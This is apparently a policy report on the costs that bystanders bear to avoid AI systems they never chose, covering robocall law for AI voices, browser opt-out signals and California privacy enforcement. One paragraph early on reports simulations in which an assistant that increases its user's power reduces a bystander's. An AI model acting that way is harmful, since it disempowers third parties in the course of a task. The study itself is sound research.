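# Exit Costs for Bystanders Who Never Chose to Interact with AI Systems

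## Who counts as a bystander, and what it costs to avoid an AI system

A bystander is someone who is affected by an AI system but neither uses nor runs it, and who did not choose the contact. AI systems now telephone people, transcribe their conversations, film them in the street, copy their websites and score their work, and many of these people are bystanders. The exit cost is everything a bystander must spend or give up to avoid the system, plus any contact that continues after they have tried.

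A bystander can encounter several AI systems in one working day. Suppose a bookkeeper answers the office phone and hears a synthetic voice offering a cheaper energy contract. Later, a colleague's AI note-taker, which records and transcribes what everyone says, joins a video meeting. On the walk home, a stranger wearing camera glasses films the street with the bookkeeper in the frame. Hanging up on the voice takes a few seconds but doesn't prevent the next call. Objecting to the note-taker means interrupting the meeting, perhaps in front of a manager. The stranger may have passed before the bookkeeper realises the glasses have a camera.

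### Users, operators and bystanders

The colleague in the meeting is a user. *Why study technology non-use?* (Baumer, Ames and colleagues, 2015) cites an engineering standard that defines a user as a person or group who uses a software product for a specific function and benefits from the system. An operator is the person or organisation that puts a system to use and directs it. The same party is often both, as with the colleague and the stranger in the glasses. The energy seller operates the phone system. The bookkeeper had no function in mind for it and so is not a user under that standard.

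Baumer and Brubaker argue in *Post-Userism* (2017) that research on human-computer interaction can hardly account for a person without first turning them into a user. In their example, someone who appears in a photograph on a social network can comment, remove a tag or ask for the photo to come down, but only if they have an account. The paper also discusses research on search engines, in which names associated with Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements hinting at an arrest record. If an employer runs such a search on a job applicant, the applicant may lose out because of a system they never used, and may never find out.

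Earlier work on people outside the user role mostly concerned people who do not use a technology. In *Non-Users Also Matter*, a chapter on the internet, Sally Wyatt (2003) classified non-users by whether they had used it before and whether they had chosen not to use it.

| | Never used it | Used it before |
|---|---|---|
| By choice | Resisters | Rejecters |
| Against their will | Excluded | Expelled |

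*Addicts without Substance?* (2020) sets out this grid and applies it to people who counted as expelled because a government ban had cut them off from social media. The grid describes access to a technology but leaves out how the technology affects people who avoid it. Even if the bookkeeper were a resister who had refused every AI product, the colleague's note-taker would still transcribe what the bookkeeper said.

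Eric Baumer's *Usees* (2015) uses its title as the name for people whom a system acts upon. *Addressing Adjacent Actor Privacy* (Pierce, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to smart home cameras. In its scheme, a passer-by whom the camera catches by accident is a bystander. A nanny whom the owner deliberately watches is a surveilled subject, or usee. A delivery driver who stands at the doorbell knowing that the owner may be looking is an incidental user. People also move between these roles. For example, the camera's owner becomes a surveilled subject if a spouse with access to the system uses it to spy on them.

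*Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience* (2023) uses consent to separate subjects from bystanders. A subject is someone the device's user means to interact with and who has given some form of consent. Everyone else nearby is a bystander, and a subject who withdraws consent becomes a bystander again. The paper keeps to these two categories, arguing that finer ones would be burdensome across settings as different as industry, exercise and conversation.

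Defining a bystander as anyone who did not choose to interact with an AI system puts the passer-by and the nanny in one group, which goes further than Pierce and colleagues would. Using one word for both hides a difference in power, since the passer-by can cross the road while a nanny who objects may lose a job. But the definition lets us ask what it would take for either of them to get away.

People who agreed to something related are harder to classify. The bookkeeper accepted a job that came with meetings, but whether that amounts to accepting the note-taker is open to dispute. Interviews in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) suggest treating the two agreements separately, because consent to a job may not cover what the job turns into. When one interviewee was screened for content moderation work, the employer described the job as slightly challenging and showed samples. The material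 that then arrived came directly from the war in the interviewee's home country.

A system can also affect a bystander without phoning, filming or recording anyone. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied AI assistants that help one person in a space shared with others. In their simulations, where software agents moved around simple grid worlds, an assistant that increased its user's power to influence events could reduce a bystander's. The effect appeared in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated worlds, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities. These percentages come from simplified environments and do not estimate how often the effect occurs in real homes or offices. Because the effect can occur even when an assistant is meant to help, a bystander cannot rely on an operator's good intentions.

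### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gave "exit" its usual meaning in social science. Hirschman asked what people do when a firm or an organisation serves them badly. Some leave, as when customers buy elsewhere, union members quit, or parents move a child from a public school to a private one. Hirschman called this exit, and each person can do it alone and without explanation. Others stay and complain, or join together to press for change, as car buyers might press a manufacturer for safer cars. He called this voice. He treated exit as generally costless unless loyalty holds a person back, and voice as costly because it takes time, effort and sometimes money.

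Hirschman's scheme assumes a relationship that a person can end. When a customer leaves, the firm loses revenue and learns that something is wrong. The bookkeeper never bought energy from the company behind the synthetic voice, so the company loses almost nothing when the bookkeeper hangs up, and it learns very little. Complaints, which Hirschman calls voice, are also weaker, because in his account they get much of their force from the threat of leaving, and a bystander has no business to withdraw. This is one reason some writers have proposed a legal right to avoid AI.

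Hirschman described a position close to the bystander's when he discussed public goods. A parent can take a child out of the public schools, he observed, but the family still lives in a society that those schools shape, so in one sense it cannot leave. Similarly, a person who declines to buy camera glasses can still appear in other people's footage on a busy street.

The fit is better in some cases. The bookkeeper has a tie to an employer and could avoid the colleague's note-taker by quitting, but that would be far worse than the nuisance. Bystanders can also gain leverage through people who do have a tie. A client who dislikes being on the transcript can take the account to another firm, and the firm will notice. Bystanders in the cold call and glasses cases have no such leverage.

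### The four parts of exit cost

People have to notice a system before they can avoid it. An AI note-taker appears in the list of participants, but a camera in a pair of glasses is harder to spot. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of research on the devices, reports a study in which 15 wearers of camera glasses described how glare, distance, crowds and unfamiliarity could obscure the indicator meant to warn others. These are wearers' impressions, and the study did not measure how often bystanders miss the warning. Pierce and colleagues found that people near home cameras also cannot reliably tell by looking whether the device is on. People who never find out about a system spend no time avoiding it and are fully exposed to it, so a low figure for time spent can mean that people didn't know the system was there.

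Next, the bystander has to make the request, which means working out who the operator is, finding a way to contact them, stating the refusal and sometimes proving who they are. In Baumer and Brubaker's example, the person in the photograph must open an account, and so become a user, to object to a service they wanted nothing to do with. The request can also damage goodwill. Asking a colleague to switch off a note-taker differs from asking a stranger to take off a pair of glasses. For this kind of reason, *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 potential bystanders, varied both the place and whether the parties knew each other.

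Design can determine whether a camera's owner or the neighbour does the work of protecting the neighbour's privacy. One idea from Pierce and colleagues was a setting that nudges owners to block out their neighbours' windows, which would take the owner a few minutes. Another was a device that confuses the camera with infrared light, which the neighbour would have to buy and install in their own window. The team tested its concepts on only 11 people and regarded most of them as speculative.

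When bystanders cannot make a request, or no request works, they can only give up the place or service. Sometimes this is a small loss. Baumer and Brubaker describe a study of a public display that changed the flow of foot traffic because people took detours to avoid it. The loss is much larger for the people described in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, whose online contributions train AI models without their agreement and whose only recourse is often "dramatic non-use". One interviewee said the choice was to leave the community or be "relinquished to having your data used". Similarly, the ethicist Odia Kane (2026) writes in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that a person who abstains from smartphones protects their data but loses touch with their community. For the bookkeeper, the equivalent is leaving the meeting and losing any say in its decisions.

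Remaining exposure is the contact a person still has with AI systems after opting out, because some operators are exempt, unaware of the refusal or unwilling to comply. It can also occur when another operator collects the same information. Kane gives the example of someone who turns off location tracking in a social media app while a ride-hailing app, where it stays on, continues to collect their location. Kane is writing about users, who at least have a settings page. A bystander may have to refuse several operators over the same fact without ever learning which of them held it.

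### An illustrative count

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 AI systems reach one person in a year and that refusing each takes 10 minutes. Refusing all 30 separately takes 300 minutes, or five hours. If one registry covers all 30, a single entry takes 10 minutes. If the operators of a fifth of the systems ignore the registry, six systems still reach the person.

The registry saves 290 minutes but does not by itself reduce the number of operators who ignore a refusal. If the same six would also have ignored a personal request, the bystander is exposed to six operators with or without the registry.

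People can send separate requests only to systems they have noticed. If the person knows about only 10 of the 30 systems, separate requests take 100 minutes. If a fifth of those 10 ignore the request, those 2 and the 20 that the person never knew about still reach them, for a total of 22, compared with 6 under the registry. On these assumptions, covering unnoticed systems matters at least as much as saving time.

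Counting the systems that ignore a refusal can also mislead. Suppose the six that ignore the registry each call four times a month and the other 24 call once. The refusal then cuts the person's calls from 48 a month to 24, although four-fifths of the systems comply. The sum leaves out giving up a place or service altogether, because there is no obvious way to convert a missed meeting or an abandoned community into minutes.

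### Opt-outs, prior consent and defaults

An opt-out rule lets an operator contact people who have said nothing, until they object. An opt-in rule, also called prior consent, requires the operator to get their agreement first.

An opt-out signal is a machine-readable message that communicates a refusal automatically, such as a header that a browser sends with each page request, or a line in robots.txt, the file in which a website gives instructions to automated visitors. A registry is a central list on which people or places record a refusal once for many operators. Operators can ignore both unless a rule obliges them to comply. Where an operator must get prior consent, a bystander needs neither, because silence counts as refusal.

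An opt-out rule leaves bystanders to notice the system and ask to be excluded, while a prior consent rule requires the operator to find each person and ask, which is easy in a meeting of six and close to impossible on a crowded street. Asking is also a form of contact, so a phone call seeking permission to phone someone has already interrupted them. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* notes that the consent mechanisms it reviews for augmented reality mainly serve the device's own user, and that adapting them to negotiation with bystanders is a separate design problem. Agreement does not always mean much either, since most internet users, as Kane points out, do not read the terms they accept.

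Defaults matter because most people leave them unchanged, and bystanders often do not know that there is anything to change. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) applies this idea to websites and AI training. European copyright law's opt-out assumes that each rightholder decides whether to use it, but many site owners rely on a platform that writes robots.txt for them. The paper hypothesizes that an opt-out the platform switches on by default will stay on at most of its sites, while one that owners must switch on themselves will remain rare. If so, the number of recorded opt-outs reflects the platforms' settings at least as much as the owners' wishes, and a low number is weak evidence that people do not mind. The paper also expects professionally managed sites to opt out more often than ordinary ones, because opting out takes resources. If the same holds for individuals, an opt-out rule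 leaves the people with the least time and technical help most exposed.

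## Automated phone calls and the rules on robocalls

Telephone law in the United States combines prior consent requirements with opt-outs, and a person's protection depends on whether the voice is artificial, the type of line and the purpose of the call. The energy seller needed no agreement to call the bookkeeper's office phone with a synthetic voice, because federal law requires none for sales calls to ordinary business landlines. It would have needed prior written agreement to make the same call to the bookkeeper's mobile.

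### Consent before an artificial voice

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 forbids calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. The ban covers mobile numbers, home lines and a few other lines, such as emergency numbers and hospital patients' rooms. Callers need no consent in an emergency, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, can exempt other kinds of call. By contrast, US law allows commercial email until the recipient opts out.

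FCC rules require callers to get a person's signed consent, on paper or electronically, before making a robocall that advertises something. For informational robocalls, such as appointment reminders, giving the business a phone number usually counts as consent.

Consent to sales calls can also reach more companies than people expect. Price comparison websites collect this consent and pass it to other companies, so ticking one box could authorise calls from a long list of sellers. The FCC tried to close this loophole with *Targeting and Eliminating Unlawful Text Messages*, a 2023 order that required consent for one seller at a time. A federal appeals court struck down that requirement before it took effect, and the FCC (2025) then deleted it from the rules. Someone who asks a website for one insurance quote may therefore get calls from several AI sales agents, whose operators can each claim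 to have consent.

People who receive an unlawful robocall can sue the caller under the TCPA for their actual loss or $500 per call, whichever is greater, and a judge can triple the sum if the caller broke the law knowingly. Without the $500 minimum, hardly anyone would go to court over a few lost seconds. But recipients first have to find out who called, which is hard when the caller displays a false number. State attorneys general can also sue, and the FCC can impose fines.

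### The Do Not Call Registry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened the National Do Not Call Registry in 2003. A person registers a phone number once, for free, and sellers must then stop making sales calls to it, whether a human or a machine is speaking. The FCC extended the protection to text messages in its 2023 order. Sellers pay for access to the list, which from 1 October 2026 costs $85 per area code or $23,425 for the whole country (Rijo, 2026, *Telemarketers face $85 per area code*).

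The registry does not stop calls from political campaigns, charities or pollsters. A company may also keep calling for 18 months after a person buys something from it. The registry does not cover business numbers, so the bookkeeper's employer could not have used it to stop the energy seller's calls.

| | TCPA consent rule | Do Not Call Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Calls covered | Artificial or prerecorded voice, for any purpose the FCC has not exempted | Sales calls and texts, human or automated |
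| Lines covered | Mobiles, home lines and a few sensitive lines | Mobiles and home lines |
| What the person must do | Nothing | Register once |
| When the person can sue | After one unlawful call | After more than one call from the same company within 12 months |

Both rules work only on callers who obey them or can be caught. Americans receive billions of illegal robocalls each month, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*, published in November 2026. In a population of about 340 million, each billion calls is roughly three a month per person, including children. The FCC receives more complaints about illegal robocalls than about any other subject, and complaints probably reflect only a small part of the annoyance, since hanging up is much quicker than filing one.

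A fraudster has no reason to pay $23,425 for a do-not-call list, so regulators have turned to the phone companies that carry the calls. In April 2026, FCC chairman Brendan Carr complained that some originating providers, the companies that first put a call onto the network, were not doing enough to vet their customers (Carr, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*). On 19 November the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers, to prevent scam calls and Chinese cyber espionage (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Measures like these can reduce unwanted calls without asking the recipient to do anything, and they can work on callers who would ignore any opt-out. However, a blocked caller can look for a less careful provider.

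### Are AI voices artificial?

For three decades, most robocalls used recorded voices, and it was unclear whether the 1991 wording covered software that can hold a conversation. The question became urgent in January 2024, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The call suggested that they skip the state's presidential primary and "save" their votes for the general election, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

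In February 2024 the FCC voted unanimously to confirm that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA. The existing consent requirement therefore applied to calls that used them, and people could claim the same $500 for violations. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire call, $6 million for breaking its rules on false caller ID. A state jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025.

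The FCC's ruling is less secure than a statute. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial judges in private lawsuits need not follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA. A judge could now decide independently whether an AI voice is "artificial". Judges are unlikely to disagree with the FCC on that point, given the ordinary meaning of the word, but the decision leaves the agency's more debatable interpretations open to challenge.

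FCC rules require a message in an artificial voice to identify the business or person responsible for the call at the start, but they do not require the caller to disclose the use of AI. In August 2024 the FCC proposed that callers should disclose it both when they ask for consent to such calls and at the beginning of each call. The changes the FCC adopted in 2026 do not include this proposal, although EU law does contain a duty to disclose AI. Americans can refuse artificial voices in general, but as the voices become more convincing, some people will have a legal claim without knowing it because they will not realize the voice was artificial.

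### Taking consent back

People who have agreed to robocalls can withdraw their consent, and the procedure for doing so also matters to bystanders who never agreed. Phone companies reissue old numbers, so someone with a new mobile number may receive payment reminders meant for its previous owner. That person may be able to sue, but asking the caller to stop is the practical way to end the calls.

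In 2015 the FCC decided that people could revoke consent in any reasonable manner, including ways the caller had not chosen. The FCC's *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers To Stop Robocalls* (2024) kept that principle and gave callers ten business days to comply. Under a provision of the 2024 order that became known as "revoke all", a bank whose customer replied "stop" to a payment reminder would have to end all robocalls and automated texts that required the customer's consent, including those from other departments.

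The "revoke all" provision was due to take effect on 11 April 2025, but the FCC postponed it for a year after trade associations for banks and debt collectors objected that it would require a "substantial amount of work across multiple systems". In January 2026 the FCC postponed it again, to 31 January 2027. The law firm Manatt's *FCC Delays “Revoke All” Provision of New Revocation Rules* explains that other parts of the 2024 order started on time, including a ban on callers insisting on a single way to opt out.

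The FCC replaced the provision before that date arrived. It released the new order, FCC 26-67, on 1 October 2026, and the changes took effect on 25 November. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, summarises the two main ones:

- A caller may treat a refusal of an informational call or text as covering only that category of message. Refusing a sales call still ends all sales robocalls from that caller.
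- A caller may name an exclusive way to opt out and ignore refusals that arrive by any other route. It can choose a key press or spoken command during the call, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or phone number, and it may offer more than one. It must state the method clearly on the call or in the text. A caller that names no method must still accept any reasonable refusal.

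The FCC had explained its reasons three weeks earlier in a draft, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). Under "revoke all", a customer tired of payment reminders could unknowingly switch off fraud alerts, login codes and warnings of power cuts. The American Bankers Association cited a survey in which 62 per cent of respondents worried that the rule would harm them by forcing their bank to stop all its messages. The survey measured fears about a rule that had never been in force, and the association has an interest in the outcome. Still, the problem is real, because a person who loses a fraud alert after rejecting a reminder incurs an exit cost they never intended.

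The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, supported letting people opt out of only one type of message, on two conditions: the message should make clear that the opt-out covers only that type, and the caller should provide an automated way to stop everything. The FCC adopted the change without either condition and asked for further comment on whether to require a way to stop everything, which one commenter had said would burden callers. The FCC had argued that people did not realise how much a "stop" would end. Under the new rule, people can make the opposite mistake of replying "stop" to one message and believing they have ended them all.

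The amended rule does not define a category, so the amount of extra work depends on how callers divide their messages. Suppose a utility company sends payment reminders, outage warnings, appointment notices, surveys and energy-saving tips. A customer who wants none of them may need five refusals instead of one, and can refuse each category by reply only after a message of that type arrives. The FCC regarded the burden of additional requests as minimal. That is plausible for a customer with one utility, but less so for someone whose phone number used to belong to a person with many creditors, because the new owner wants no messages at all and does not know which companies hold the number.

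Callers also wanted exclusive opt-out methods because of the cost of handling refusals by hand. Under the older standard, a customer could email, write a letter or tell a member of staff, and the business had to recognise each as a valid request. Some commenters accused litigants of avoiding the simple opt-out and using ambiguous phrases so that they could sue when the system missed them. The National Consumer Law Center supported exclusive methods too, provided that they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed. The FCC did refuse to let debt collectors insist on the methods in the regulations on debt collection, which require people to ask in writing for calls to stop.

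An AI voice weakens the callers' argument about ambiguity. A recording cannot recognise "please don't ring this number again", but software that conducts a sales conversation should be able to recognise the sentence and record a refusal. The new rule still allows an operator to name a website as the only way to opt out, so a person who has just refused aloud must remember an address, visit it later and enter their number. Requiring operators to honour a spoken refusal during any conversational AI call would save the bystander these steps and add little work for the operator.

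A separate change applies to banks, which could already send fraud alerts to mobiles without consent, but only to numbers the customer had given them. They may now also use a number that an authorised family member supplied, that the customer called from, or that appears in another financial institution's records. Banks may send no more than three messages per incident over three days and must honour opt-outs immediately. The change will help some customers stop a theft in time. It also makes banks more likely to reach the wrong person, and the FCC encouraged them to check its database of reassigned numbers.

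The FCC has asked whether to shorten the deadline for honouring a refusal, possibly to seven business days. It also asked whether recipients should be able to refuse by replying "stop" to any automated text, and whether a refusal given to one company should apply to its affiliates. Reply comments are due by 28 December 2026.

### The request to exempt political calls

On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers ring mobile phones with artificial voices without prior consent. According to the Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the exemption would cover noncommercial political calls from any group and expressly include AI-generated voices. Each caller could ring a number up to three times in 30 days, and would have to provide an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list. The same conditions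 already apply to noncommercial recorded calls to home landlines.

The group wanted to reach voters before the midterm elections on 3 November, including in more languages, and argued that the current rules chill political speech. Its president, David McIntosh, said that the FCC already exempts some calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctors' appointments, and that the Constitution protects conversations with voters at least as strongly. Political callers made a related argument in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), when the TCPA exempted calls to collect government debts. The Supreme Court agreed that the law could not favour those calls over political ones, but it removed the debt exemption and left the ban on robocalls in place. The ruling therefore gives McIntosh's comparison some support, but a court that accepted it could narrow the delivery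 exemption instead of allowing political calls.

Critics focused on deception and the number of calls. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that campaigns would use the technology to mislead voters when there was little time to correct the record. Common Cause, a democracy advocacy group, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center also opposed the request.

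The deception argument is weaker than it first appears. The consent rule was already in force but did not prevent the New Hampshire call or an earlier campaign in 2020, described by ABC News, in which callers falsely warned voters in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest. Two hoaxers received a fine of about $5.1 million under the TCPA for the 2020 calls. Several laws against voter intimidation and fraud would survive an exemption. However, an exemption would remove a penalty that applies without proof that the message was false, and that penalty has some value as a deterrent.

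If ten groups each used their full allowance, a voter could receive 30 calls in a month without any group breaking the law. The voter would have to opt out ten times to stop them, because the Do Not Call Registry does not cover political calls and each group would keep its own list. Under the present rule, the groups must ask for consent before calling, so the voter does not have to opt out. AI callers also make it easier for campaigns to use their full allowance, since they no longer need volunteers to hold the conversations.

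The FCC took comments until 19 October. The Dispute Index still listed the request as pending on 20 October, two weeks before the election.

### British rules on the same calls

Under the United Kingdom's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003, an automated marketing call requires the subscriber's prior consent, whether the subscriber is an individual or a company. For live marketing calls, the UK uses opt-outs, with one register for individuals and another for companies. If a synthetic voice counts as automated, the bookkeeper's employer would have protection against the energy seller that it lacks in the US. However, the regulations refer to recorded matter, a term that fits speech generated during the call less well than the American word "artificial" does.

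British law also treats political campaigning as marketing. During the 2005 general election, the Scottish National Party phoned voters with a recorded message from the actor Sean Connery, and a tribunal rejected the party's argument that the consent rule did not apply to it. British bystanders can claim compensation only for damage and have no equivalent of the $500 award, so they depend largely on the Information Commissioner, the national data protection regulator, to enforce the rules.

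### AI assistants that phone businesses

Some AI systems phone businesses when a customer asks them to, which makes them user-triggered agents. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, which phoned a hair salon and a restaurant to arrange bookings. In 2025 Google began offering people in the US an AI service that calls local businesses to ask about prices and availability. In these calls, the customer is the user and the worker who answers is a bystander.

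Robocall law offers very little to workers who answer a business's phone. The TCPA consent rule covers calls to a mobile but not to a shop's ordinary landline, so a self-employed plumber who uses a mobile has a better claim than the receptionist of a large garage. But the FCC has said since 1992 that people who knowingly give out a phone number have invited calls to it, so a plumber who advertises a mobile number for enquiries may have agreed to the calls in advance.

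It may also be unclear whom to sue. In 2015 the FCC decided that when a user chose the recipients of an app's text invitations and told the app to send them, the user was the sender. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI assistants, the legally responsible caller could be the customer who asked the assistant to book a haircut, and few salons would sue that customer.

Telemarketing rules cover calls that sell something, so the Do Not Call Registry and the British marketing rules do not apply when a customer's AI assistant calls a business to buy. The registry would not apply anyway, because the line belongs to a business. The FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024) extended protection to businesses by banning material misrepresentations in sales calls to them. This would help the bookkeeper if the synthetic voice lied about its energy prices, but not a receptionist whose caller only wants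 the price of new tyres.

Otherwise, protection depends on the operator's own policy. After criticism of the Duplex demonstration, Google said that the system would identify itself, and it has let businesses switch off such calls in their Google listing settings. This is an easy exit for the owner, but it covers only one company's assistant. The person who answers the phone usually cannot change the setting. They can hang up, but this may lose the business a booking and get them reprimanded, so their realistic option is to complain to the manager.

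If a customer asks an assistant to compare tyre prices at ten garages and each call takes three minutes, workers spend 30 minutes answering, 27 of them at garages that make no sale. A customer phoning in person would also need 30 minutes to make all ten calls, and might stop after three. With an assistant, extra calls take the customer almost no effort, but each still takes a worker's time. Many owners will want the calls, because they may bring in customers who would never have phoned. But the owner gets the sale, and the workers who answer the extra calls have no separate right to refuse them.

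## Browser signals: Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Someone who reads a news website is a bystander to the advertising companies whose code runs on its pages, because they chose the website but not those companies. When a page loads, the code makes the browser contact each company's server, which can store a cookie (a small file containing an identification number) on the reader's device. If a company's code also runs on a pharmacy's website, the company can recognise the browser there and link the two visits. Its software uses the combined history to predict which advertisements will work on that person.

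To refuse these companies one at a time, the reader would first have to find out who they are. In 2007 consumer and privacy groups asked the FTC for a national Do Not Track list like the Do Not Call Registry, as Zimmeck recounts in *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (2026). But a telemarketer can check a phone number against a list before dialling, and browsers have no public number to check. In 2009 two privacy researchers, Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm, instead wrote a Firefox add-on that sent a refusal with every page request.

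### What Do Not Track sent

A browser sends lines of technical information, called headers, with each request for a page, image or script. When Do Not Track was on, the browser added the header "DNT: 1" to its requests to the website and to every outside company whose content the page loaded. The header did not include the user's name or a list of forbidden practices.

The Do Not Track header, like a line in robots.txt, blocked nothing by itself, and no law required recipients to act on it. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, and most operators complied by stating in their privacy policies that they did not respond to it.

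### How Do Not Track failed

In 2010, the FTC recommended that browsers let users refuse tracking. Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple added Do Not Track to their browsers in 2011, and Google added it to Chrome in 2012. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, created a working group to define how recipients of the Do Not Track header should respond. Browser makers, advertisers, researchers and privacy groups took part.

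Advertisers and privacy advocates could not agree on what "tracking" meant in Do Not Track. Advertisers were willing to stop choosing advertisements based on the browsing history of people who opted out, but they wanted to keep collecting that history for purposes such as market research and measuring how well advertisements worked. Privacy advocates wanted most of the collection to stop.

In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, replied that its members need not honour a signal that a browser maker had switched on. Mozilla also thought that the choice should come from the user, and left the setting off by default in Firefox. Roy Fielding, who co-edited the draft standard, wrote a change to the widely used Apache server software that discarded the signal whenever it came from Internet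 Explorer 10. He titled the change "Apache does not tolerate deliberate abuse of open standards", and Apache's developers reversed it a few weeks later.

The Digital Advertising Alliance left the working group in September 2013. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* page lists eight full in-person meetings between September 2011 and May 2013, and none after that. The group closed on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", according to the notice Jia (2019) sent to W3C members. Browser makers have since been removing the Do Not Track setting.

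Microsoft's decision to turn Do Not Track on by default gave advertisers a respectable reason to ignore the signal from Internet Explorer, but most also ignored it from Firefox, where users had switched it on themselves. Disagreement over what the signal meant was a real obstacle, but a willing company could have picked a strict definition and followed it. Twitter honoured the signal from 2012 to 2017, and no regulator could object when it stopped.

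The lack of a legal penalty is the most convincing explanation for Do Not Track's failure. An advertising company that complied alone would have lost data, and probably revenue, to competitors that did not. A penalty can change that calculation because it applies to the competitors too. The experience of Global Privacy Control, Do Not Track's successor, supports this explanation only partly. The later laws supplied a penalty and a definition together, so nobody can tell how much a penalty alone would have achieved.

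### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC), launched in 2020, works almost the same way as Do Not Track. The browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests and makes the same value available to any code running on the page. Unlike Do Not Track, GPC counts in California as a formal opt-out request under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which lets residents forbid a business to sell or share their personal information. "Sharing" here means passing information to another company, with or without payment, for advertising based on a person's activity across different sites.

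California has required businesses to honour the Global Privacy Control signal since January 2021. Colorado followed in July 2024, Connecticut in January 2025, New Jersey in July 2025 and Oregon in January 2026 (Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues, 2025, *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*). More than half of the 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws now require or at least recommend that organisations respect such signals (Gilbert, 2026, *What to expect when you’re expecting the Global Privacy Control*).

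After a refusal, a website may still collect and use information about its visitors. It may also pass the information to contractors, which the law calls service providers, if they agree not to sell it or use it for their own business. The CCPA covers only companies that earn at least $25 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 Californians in the ways the law specifies, or make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

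The signal also comes from a browser, so a business can apply it to a person's account only if it can link the two. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical customers. Caleb visits a shop's website without logging in, so the shop must stop selling data linked to that browser but cannot connect the opt-out to his account. Angela is logged in, so the opt-out covers her account as well. If she later logs in from a second device that does not send the signal, the shop may not treat the missing signal as permission to sell her data.

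Under the draft, a business may ask people to reconsider. It may point out that the signal conflicts with a customer's earlier settings and invite them to consent to the sale of their data. If the customer belongs to a loyalty scheme that depends on data sharing, the business may ask whether they really intend to leave it. If they don't confirm, the business may ignore the signal for that scheme. The business must also display whether it has processed the refusal. Do Not Track gave no such confirmation, so people could not tell whether the setting had done anything.

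If a person's browser supports the signal, turning it on takes a few clicks on each device. The rest of the exit cost depends on how many sites comply.

### Enforcement in California

California's attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) enforce the CCPA. The attorney general brought the Sephora and Disney cases below, and CalPrivacy brought the others.

| Company | Date | Fine or settlement | Main failure concerning opt-outs |
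|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | 2022 | $1.2 million | Ignored the signal |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Ignored the signal |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Opt-outs failed across Disney+ and Hulu |
| PlayOn Sports | February 2026 | $1.1 million | Ignored the signal and offered no adequate alternative |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | Ignored the signal; cookie controls did not work properly |
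| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | Some trackers ignored the signal |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Did not process the signal; made opting out needlessly hard |

According to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), the FedEx decision confirms that the law protects individuals even when one business is dealing with another. A Californian bookkeeper who arranges a parcel delivery online for an employer therefore has a right to refuse trackers, but not to refuse sales calls to the office landline.

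In 2026, CalPrivacy's investigators clicked "Decline All" in a pop-up on the website of Polaris, an off-road vehicle maker, and found that the click itself sent personal information to Meta (De La Torre, 2026, *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*). Some trackers on the site also sent the browser to an advertising company, which redirected it to several others so that they could match their identification numbers, a practice called cookie syncing. CalPrivacy counted at least five violations for each affected visit.

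The law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional. At the lower rate, five violations per visit come to $12,500, so Polaris's whole fine would have covered about 73 visits, while the order concerned nearly three years of traffic. The maximum penalty therefore poorly predicts what a company will pay, and a large advertiser might reasonably treat the actual fines as a business expense.

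A settlement reached in the same month may be a stronger deterrent. CalPrivacy also announced an order against Filson, a clothing retailer, in *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Filson paid only $217,987 because it could not afford a multi-million-dollar fine, but it must stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising technology companies until it can certify that it complies. This order protects visitors directly, whereas a fine protects them only if it changes the company's behaviour.

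None of this money goes to the people whose opt-outs the companies ignored. The CCPA lets individuals sue over certain data breaches, but it doesn't let them sue over an ignored opt-out, as the robocall law does. A person who notices that a site has disregarded the signal can instead complain to a regulator.

### AB 566 and the new rules

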